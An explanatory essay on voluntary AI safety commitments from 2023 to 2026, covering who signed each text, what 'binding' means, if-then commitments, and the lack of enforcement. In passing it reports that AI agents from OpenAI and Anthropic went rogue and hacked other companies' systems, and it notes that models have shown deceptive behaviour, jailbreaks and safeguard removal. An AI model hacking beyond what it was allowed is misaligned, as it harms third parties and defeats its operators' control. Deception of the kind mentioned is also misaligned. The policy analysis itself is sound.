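# The limits of voluntary AI safety commitments: whom they bind, who stays outside, and whether adversaries are constrained

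## The commitments and who has signed them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and release their systems. No law requires companies to make these promises or keep them. The White House announced the first large set in July 2023, and five more rounds followed by December 2026, three of them in the last ten weeks. In the United States, these promises remain the main check on the most capable systems because Congress has not agreed on a statute, and Executive Order 14409 of 2026 calls for developers to cooperate but disclaims any power to license them.

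A signatory is a company or state that has signed a given commitment, and an outsider is a developer, state or criminal group that has not. The same organization can be a signatory to one commitment and an outsider to another. Google, for example, signed the American accord of September 2026 but not the Paris declaration six weeks later.

### Frontier models, weights and the dangers at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer.

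Training such a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without permission from the company that trained it. Most of the leading American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut customers off. Other developers publish the weights. Outside researchers can study and adapt these open-weight models freely, but the developers can no longer control or recall them.

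The commitments mainly cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them or help criminals break in. A model capable enough in biology or chemistry might give an untrained person help that once required an expert. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. By autumn 2026, hacking and loss of control had begun to overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

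### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September it added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House announcement of the September round sets out eight promises. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity;
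- share information about managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics;
- invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased weights;
- help third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to let users know when AI has generated content;
- publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
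- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

A company can meet the last of these without changing anything, since it describes the business it is already in. The promise on testing requires more, but Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on the July round for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the text did not explicitly tie test results to the decision to release a model. A company could run its tests, find something alarming and still release the model without clearly breaking its word.

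The signatories agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. This rules out release through theft or carelessness, but still allows deliberate publication. Ee and O'Brien noted that Meta had already published some of its most advanced models while most of the other signatories had held theirs back, and they were unsurprised that the companies had reached no common position on publication.

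The July text covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording excludes models that only match the best available at the time, as well as models from developers some months behind.

All seven July signatories were American. The September round added Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability, but no companies from China, the Gulf or the European Union. While preparing the commitments, the administration consulted twenty governments, including those of the United Arab Emirates and India but not China's. Officials presented the commitments as a "bridge to government action", with an executive order in preparation and legislation to follow.

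### Seoul, and the first Paris summit

Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the next in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. These went further than the White House promises by tying companies' decisions about their models to the results of tests.

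Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability triggers. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced. If it could find no way to keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. This kind of promise is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company will not release it without safeguard Y. The signatories also agreed to assign responsibility for the framework inside the company and to tell the public how they were carrying it out. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

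The Seoul commitments had the widest reach of any round. The sixteen signatories included Zhipu AI of Beijing, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, Mistral AI of France, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, were not among the sixteen.

The governments and companies planned to address their differing thresholds at the next summit, in Paris, by agreeing on red lines, meaning levels of risk that would call for international measures. But the AI Action Summit, held there on 10 and 11 February 2025, "went the other way", as TVC News put it. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards the adoption of AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*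 (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and had too little on national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

That statement is easy to confuse with the Paris declaration of November 2026, which has a different text and a different set of signatories.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

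The next American round came from a different administration, and the president signed it himself. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives put their names to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company promised four layers of control, whose wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

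1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are also to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
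3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The scheme resembles the way a listed company supervises its accounts, and it has the same limit. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" takes the intention as given. A company with weak controls that work as designed would pass, because the four layers contain no list of forbidden capabilities and no condition for release. The Joint Commitment is therefore less demanding than the 2024 Seoul commitments on if-then promises. It is more demanding on outside checking, since the companies in 2023 had promised independent testing of their models but no audit of their own procedures. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) pointed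 out that the companies already did or had promised some of the steps.

The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but the sentence doesn't specify when or by whom. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Trump had promised earlier the same day that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". He described the accord as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it.

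On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what Semafor still called a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to set up their internal safety teams and their partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The board committees and the internal controls that the evaluators are supposed to audit are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

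Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments but have not signed the Joint Commitment. No developer based outside the United States has signed it either.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada calls it the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). States and companies signed the same document, which is unusual in this series.

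The signatories made three broad promises. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accepted responsibility according to each party's role, and they agreed to share information and early warnings about serious incidents. They listed the dangers of misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control".

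In the part of the declaration addressed to them, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down wherever it is within their control, including during training and internal use, which is the most concrete new promise of 2026. They commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the danger that someone will remove the safeguards. The declaration mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests by editing its weights. No developer promised to withhold weights, which is unsurprising given that the signatories include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

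In one clause that comes close to law, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This creates no new obligation in countries where the authority has set no standard or where its standard is already mandatory. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk of the kind that the Seoul participants had hoped to agree on.

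The lists of signatories differ slightly. The Canadian page, published the same day, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Four companies are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face), four are European (Mistral AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs), and the other two are Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan. According to the page, the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, published the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana withdrew or was left off by mistake. The wording was apparently still being revised too, since the French and Dutch versions include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities and the Canadian one does not.

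Neither the United States nor China signed, and Google and Meta also stayed out, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States chose not to sign even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement but appears on the Dutch list in 2026.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are the latest and loosest of the texts. They grew out of a meeting between King Charles III and AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private discussions of public affairs, published them on 4 December. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation says it does not aim to "prescribe a regulatory system".

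The ten principles include the claims that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power should not be unaccountable, that human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate" and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern work, education, the environment and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Most are so general that nobody could prove a breach. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) summarises press reports of firmer provisions under the headings, including one that anyone facing a very serious decision on health, justice, education or security should have a human to appeal to if AI played a part in it. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, saw the generality as a virtue. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), he praises the initiative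 because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values.

It is unclear who has signed the principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to people who "contributed to the development" of the principles, including participants from those five companies and Amazon. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) states that the document has no list of signatories. The foundation's announcement does not mention Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, though it refers to unnamed "other major technology companies".

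### Who has signed what

The table gives the Seoul signatories as they stood at the summit and combines the two Paris lists.

| Commitment | US developers | European developers | Chinese developers | Gulf developers | Other developers | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | None | None | None | None (US government announced it) |
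| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | Stability | None | None | Cohere | None (US government announced it) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral AI | Zhipu AI | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Cohere, Naver, Samsung | None (companies only) |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | None | None | None | United States (president signed) |
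| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Mistral AI, Synthesia | None | None | Cohere, Sakana AI (first list only) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 (contributors; no signatory list) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | None named | None named | None named | None named | None |

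Anthropic and OpenAI have signed every text they could have, and Google has signed all but the Paris one. Meta and xAI have signed American texts and the Seoul one, but none issued from a European capital in 2026. Only one Chinese company has signed, in 2024, and none has joined any round after Seoul. No Gulf company has signed since 2024, although Bahrain signed in Paris as a state. The Chinese government has not signed any of the three 2026 texts.

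### What it means for a promise to bind

Trump's phrase "morally binding" raises the question of what "binding" could mean when nobody can sue. People who argue about these commitments use the word in at least three senses, so they often misunderstand each other.

In the strictest sense, a commitment binds a company if the company is legally required to keep it, so that a court or regulator can order it to comply or punish it for failing to. None of the six texts creates such a duty by itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is different because it is backed by a statute. Signatories are still subject to ordinary law, as are outsiders within the same jurisdiction. Duball describes a class action in California against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a state law against computer fraud, and that claim does not depend on any promise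 OpenAI made at the White House. Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share offering, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

A promise can also bind through reputation, since a company that breaks it may be embarrassed and then lose customers or staff, or face hostile legislators. Thesis9 makes this case for the Dumfries principles, which critics can quote back at a company that ignores them. Such criticism has an audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, cited by The Straits Times, 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But reputational pressure requires observers to know who promised, exactly what they promised and whether they did it. Researchers have begun to score companies on that basis. A published safety framework with thresholds gives critics far more to check than a principle in favour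 of prudence with no list of signatories.

The third sense is pressure from a government or a customer that can withhold something the company wants. A ministry or a bank might refuse a contract to a developer that has had no outside audit. Neither needs a new law to do this, and the company may find the demand harder to resist than a regulator's fine. The Super Intelligence Force exerts this kind of pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told the laboratories in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its two heads run an intelligence office and a consumer-protection agency, so they have powers that the Joint Commitment did not give them. It is unclear whether they would use those powers against a company that missed the December deadline. LaCasse could say only that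 the repercussions, if any, are unknown.

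## The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that companies can make a promise within weeks, know their own models better than any legislator, and can revise a promise as the technology changes. Few defenders think a court could enforce these commitments, but they argue that journalists, staff and investors can hold a company to a public promise. Some, including President Trump, would be content with voluntary promises alone. Others treat the promises as drafts of later laws, and they make the most careful versions of the argument. They include Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop if-then commitments in 2023, and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford.

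### Speed and knowledge

On 16 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg was still saying that it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Thirteen days later he and the heads of five other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported took about two months to negotiate. Congress, by contrast, has been debating AI since before the first White House commitments and has not passed a statute on frontier models.

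Proposed laws can also go out of date before they pass. On the day of the September accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made the proposals of the House's own AI task force obsolete. But he also called consensus "elusive", Duball reported, which is a political difficulty. California, New York and Illinois, however, have enacted laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The argument that legislation is too slow is therefore stronger against Congress than against legislatures in general.

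Signing is also the quickest part of a voluntary commitment. The September signatories did not agree on deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies only "aim" to hold the first board reviews by the end of January.

Trump made the simplest form of the argument from expertise when he told reporters that outsiders would struggle to get into the models because they are "very complex". Wildeford develops the argument in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford argues that anyone who writes rules in advance has to guess at harms that nobody has studied well and rely on safeguards that are themselves new, and that a bad rule can last for decades. His example is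 the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects. He adds that existing law covers some of the gap in the meantime. When a political consultant cloned President Biden's voice for robocalls, regulators imposed a $6 million fine under a 1991 statute.

Companies led the technical work. When Karnofsky surveyed the field in 2024, they had produced most of the proposals for turning safety goals into specific practices. But Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had just shown how easily users could use prompts to get around the leading models' restrictions. Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them write the first draft of a rule, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance.

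### How an if-then commitment works

The Seoul signatories agreed to if-then commitments in outline in May 2024. That September, Karnofsky explained the idea in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and credited the name to an earlier paper. His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The company first chooses a tripwire, Karnofsky's term for the capability that will trigger the commitment. In this case, a model reaches the tripwire if it can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. In the paper's notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent. He does not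 fix how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point.

The company then needs a test. Ideally, novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help, and researchers would compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment because it would involve releasing real weapons. Researchers can substitute a pathogen that is harmless to people but similarly difficult to work with in the laboratory, though this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI and advise novices over a chat application, which shows where novices get stuck and produces questions that researchers can later ask a model. Most testing in 2024 was even simpler. Developers asked a model questions about chemistry and biology and checked whether it did worse than people working without AI.

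These cheap tests can clear a model but cannot show that it is dangerous. A model that fails textbook questions probably cannot coach anyone through building a weapon. One that answers them well may have memorised similar questions, or may still be of little use in a laboratory, so its developer must run a harder test or assume that the tripwire is close. Testers can also miss a capability that better prompting, further training or extra tools would bring out. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show the tripwire is near, rather than waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

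Once a model reaches the tripwire, the company must have two safeguards in place. First, it may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice. A "red team" of testers checks this by trying to extract the advice, and approves the protections only if they can't. Second, the company must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Karnofsky sees a case for ruling out publishing the weights too, since that would have the same effect as theft, but he leaves the question open because open-weight models also bring large benefits.

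If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer has to pause development at the first warning signs, because if it waits until a finished model crosses the tripwire, it is already storing that model. The companies' own policies varied in strictness on this point in 2024. OpenAI barred deployment of models that remained above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of those that remained above "high". Anthropic promised to pause as needed. Google DeepMind said it would pause "or implement additional protocols", and it had not yet specified which safeguards applied to which capability.

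A commitment may also contain an escape clause. Karnofsky suggests wording that would let a company stop complying if a developer that does not follow the same rules is close to building a more capable model. The clause keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it weakens the promise most in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

The scheme's main attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Those who expect dangerous models within a year get protections soon, and those who think such models will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. The scheme also gives the company a timetable, because if its forecasters expect a capability in two years, its security staff know how long they have to prepare. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its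 next threshold.

### Promises that can change

A company can rewrite its policy far more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposed that developers treat risk management as they treat their products, releasing early versions and improving them. He warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, but thought this approach might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

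Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has changed a commitment for good reason or simply abandoned it. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, in which case the flexibility of voluntary commitments worked as its defenders say it should. But a company could give the same explanation for dropping almost any promise.

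### How a promise gains force

Wildeford thinks that the risk to their reputation deters companies from breaking promises, as long as governments and the public pay attention. There may be legal consequences too. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that a company that broke its word could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and has acted over broken public promises before.

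Voluntary commitments could also work through negligence law, an argument Wildeford takes from work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. If most leading developers test for weapons capabilities before release, one that skips the test will find its conduct harder to defend after an accident, even if it never signed a commitment. This is one of the few ways a voluntary commitment could affect an outsider, but it works only against developers that a plaintiff can sue, and only after the harm has occurred.

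Defenders also expect practices that companies have tried voluntarily to become law. Early airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and American regulators later built on those standards. Wildeford expects AI to follow the same path, from company policies to joint commitments, then common practice and finally statutes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, includes the White House commitments and government testing before release among the "building blocks" of a federal law. The three state laws already cover safety frameworks, which companies first published voluntarily.

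Norms might spread between countries that have not agreed on treaties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little about regulating powerful models, although leading scientists from China and the West had signed joint calls for guardrails. These calls are thin evidence for a shared norm, since the scientists do not decide what companies release.

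All of this depends on people reading the promises. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that welcomed the 2024 text, complained that people paid almost no attention to what was in companies' safety policies or whether the companies followed them. Wang, Huang and colleagues have since scored companies' public conduct against the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

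### What defenders say of the September accord

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends self-regulation but is willing to see legislation follow. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered, including what Congress should do. Four days earlier, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, had argued that a federal law that overrode state laws could help consumers and industry, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for a light-touch statute, since anything heavier would have to survive a presidential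 veto.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said he hoped the whole industry could gather round it, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that Trump predicted the companies would be "policing each other". The accord doesn't quite provide for that, since none of its four layers gives one signatory a right to inspect another.

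Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that ways of addressing the risks were "still under discussion". Oversight of the auditors is an obvious gap, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

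### What would prove the defenders wrong

Most defenders concede that voluntary commitments are only a first step. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper states that they are unlikely to keep risks low on their own, because companies will race towards large commercial opportunities and developers who have promised nothing will acquire capabilities as these become cheaper. He concludes that the law should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. Wildeford calls the commitments "a beginning rather than an end" and doubts there is time for AI to follow the route aviation took. A sufficiently bad AI accident might leave no one able to learn from it, whereas older industries could learn from disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam failure in 1911 killed 78 people.

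These defenders are therefore betting that promises will become standards, audits and laws before the worst dangers arrive. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years, formal standards and outside audits would become more common after that, and regulation might be possible in two years or so. As of December 2026, three states have passed laws and six companies have agreed to hire auditors, roughly on schedule. But Congress has passed no such law, and the September accord left out the if-then terms of the Seoul text.

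The clearest evidence against if-then commitments would be a company knowingly releasing a model that had passed a tripwire without the required safeguard. It would be almost as damaging if companies repeatedly loosened thresholds shortly before their models crossed them, because that would mean they were revising thresholds to suit their release schedules. The argument from public accountability would fail if companies lost no customers, staff or contracts after well-documented breaches. And if politicians used the promises as a reason not to legislate, the promises would delay the laws they were supposed to prepare. There is already some sign of this, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for it.

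*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the thresholds for pausing development have already risen. It describes a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if a model appeared deceptive or misaligned. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. No company actually made that commitment, so none broke it. But developers may see a threshold as ordinary by the time a model reaches it, even if it seemed alarming years earlier.

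## The case that promises fail without enforcement

Critics of voluntary commitments mostly like what the companies have promised, but object that a company can break its word with few consequences and is most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release something better. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* days after the Seoul summit of 2024. It described safety frameworks as useful, but only as one layer of defence. It argued that companies "can violate them without serious repercussions" and that the pursuit of profit can weaken safety practices even where intentions are good. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, who had concluded from their time there that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves.

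After the White House accord of September 2026, Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the "only way" to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers (quoted in Duball). Pascal objects that the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public.

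### What enforcement consists of

Enforcing a promise about AI takes four things: a duty precise enough to show when a company has broken it, a person who can check, a penalty, and a body that must act on a breach. A speed limit works because it has all four, with a number on the sign, a camera that records the car, a fine set by law, and a court that has to deal with the case.

The duties have been loose from the start. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the 2023 signatories were going to test their models anyway, and that the text gave no detail about how the testing would be done or who would do it. The companies also already published some information about their models and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety, and it was unclear whether the new promise would make them publish more. Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally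 binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) similarly objects that the September accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Seoul commitments come closest to a precise duty, but each company picks the threshold it promises to respect.

The Paris declaration has the same weakness because it sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. A CeSIA textbook divides international policymaking into five stages, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, and places AI governance in the early ones, with binding agreements still to be written.

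Provisions for checking compliance have improved. In July 2023 O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the White House commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord provides for an auditor, but the company chooses the auditor, whose findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That change would prevent a company's directors from being the only people to learn of a failure.

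None of the voluntary commitments contains a penalty. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

No agency has a duty to act, either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would most likely handle a broken promise, but as Duball noted, Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to the Associated Press. The FTC chairman got a leading place on the Super Intelligence Force a few days later, but the task force does not have to act on a breach.

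No one is responsible for saying whether the promises AI companies made in 2023 still stand. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended them to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises should presumably still be in effect.

| Commitment | Duty | Who checks | Penalty in the text | Body that must act |
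|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Test before release; no result bars release | Unnamed independent experts | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Stay below thresholds that each company sets | The company, which reports to the public | None | None |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Run internal controls that each company designs | An auditor the company hires | None | None; a task force may act |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | Disclose known risks; be able to shut models down | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None | None; national authorities oversee any standards they have set |
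| Dumfries House, 2026 | General principles | Nobody | None | None |

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the September accord needs either binding enforcement or federal oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, reports that many researchers also find international efforts insufficient, because advanced AI is widely regarded as high-risk but receives less oversight than other high-risk industries.

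### Two developers and a penalty

So far the critics have shown only that the commitments lack enforcement. They also need to show that companies would break unenforced promises, and for this they rely on the race that Pascal mentions. A small game with invented numbers makes the argument easier to check.

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build their next model Safe, with full testing and safeguards, or Fast, without them. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

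| | B goes Safe | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes Safe | 50, 50 | 10, 63 |
| A goes Fast | 63, 10 | 35, 35 |

If B goes Safe, A gets 50 by going Safe and 63 by going Fast. If B goes Fast, A gets 10 by going Safe and 35 by going Fast. Fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go Fast and get 35 each, although each would get 50 if both went Safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A and B sign a promise to go Safe but breaking it has no consequences, the numbers in the table stay the same and both companies still go Fast.

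Now suppose a signatory loses 20 as a penalty for going Fast. When both have signed and B goes Safe, A gets 63 − 20 = 43 by breaking its promise and 50 by keeping it, so A keeps it, and so does B. A fairly modest penalty therefore produces the outcome that defenders of commitments hope for. But that outcome depends on trust. If A believes that B is secretly going Fast, A gets 35 − 20 = 15 by going Fast too and 10 by staying Safe, so A goes Fast and the pact fails.

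An outsider faces no penalty, so it goes Fast whatever the signatory does. Against a fast outsider, a signatory gets 15 by breaking its promise and 10 by keeping it, as just described. A penalty of 20 is therefore enough to make two signatories keep their promises, but too small to make a signatory keep its promise when racing an outsider.

With a penalty of 30, the signatory gets 5 (35 − 30) against the outsider by going Fast and 10 by staying Safe, so it stays Safe and the outsider gets 63.

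The two tipping points are 13, a developer's gain from going Fast against a safe rival (63 − 50), and 25, its gain against a fast one (35 − 10). Companies respond to the penalty they expect, which depends on the chance of getting caught. If auditors catch one breach in three, a penalty of 30 averages only 10, and even two signatories will cheat each other. A large fine doesn't help if the duty is vague, the auditor is lenient or the agency would rather not enforce it.

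A stiff penalty also creates a difficulty for the critics, because it may leave a voluntary pact with no signatories. Suppose the penalty is 30 and always collected, and each company is free to sign or stay out. If the other company signs, a company gets 50 by signing and 63 by staying out. If the other stays out, it gets 10 by signing and 35 by staying out. These are the same four numbers as in the original table, so each company does better by staying out. One would expect companies to sign readily when a breach carries no penalty and to hesitate when it does.

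There are two ways to remove the advantage of staying out. A government can apply the penalty to everyone, signatory or not, so both developers go Safe and get 50. Or the companies can agree that the pact counts only if both of them join. A company that stays out then gets 35 instead of 63, because its rival is also free to go Fast. It would get 50 by joining, so joining is the better choice.

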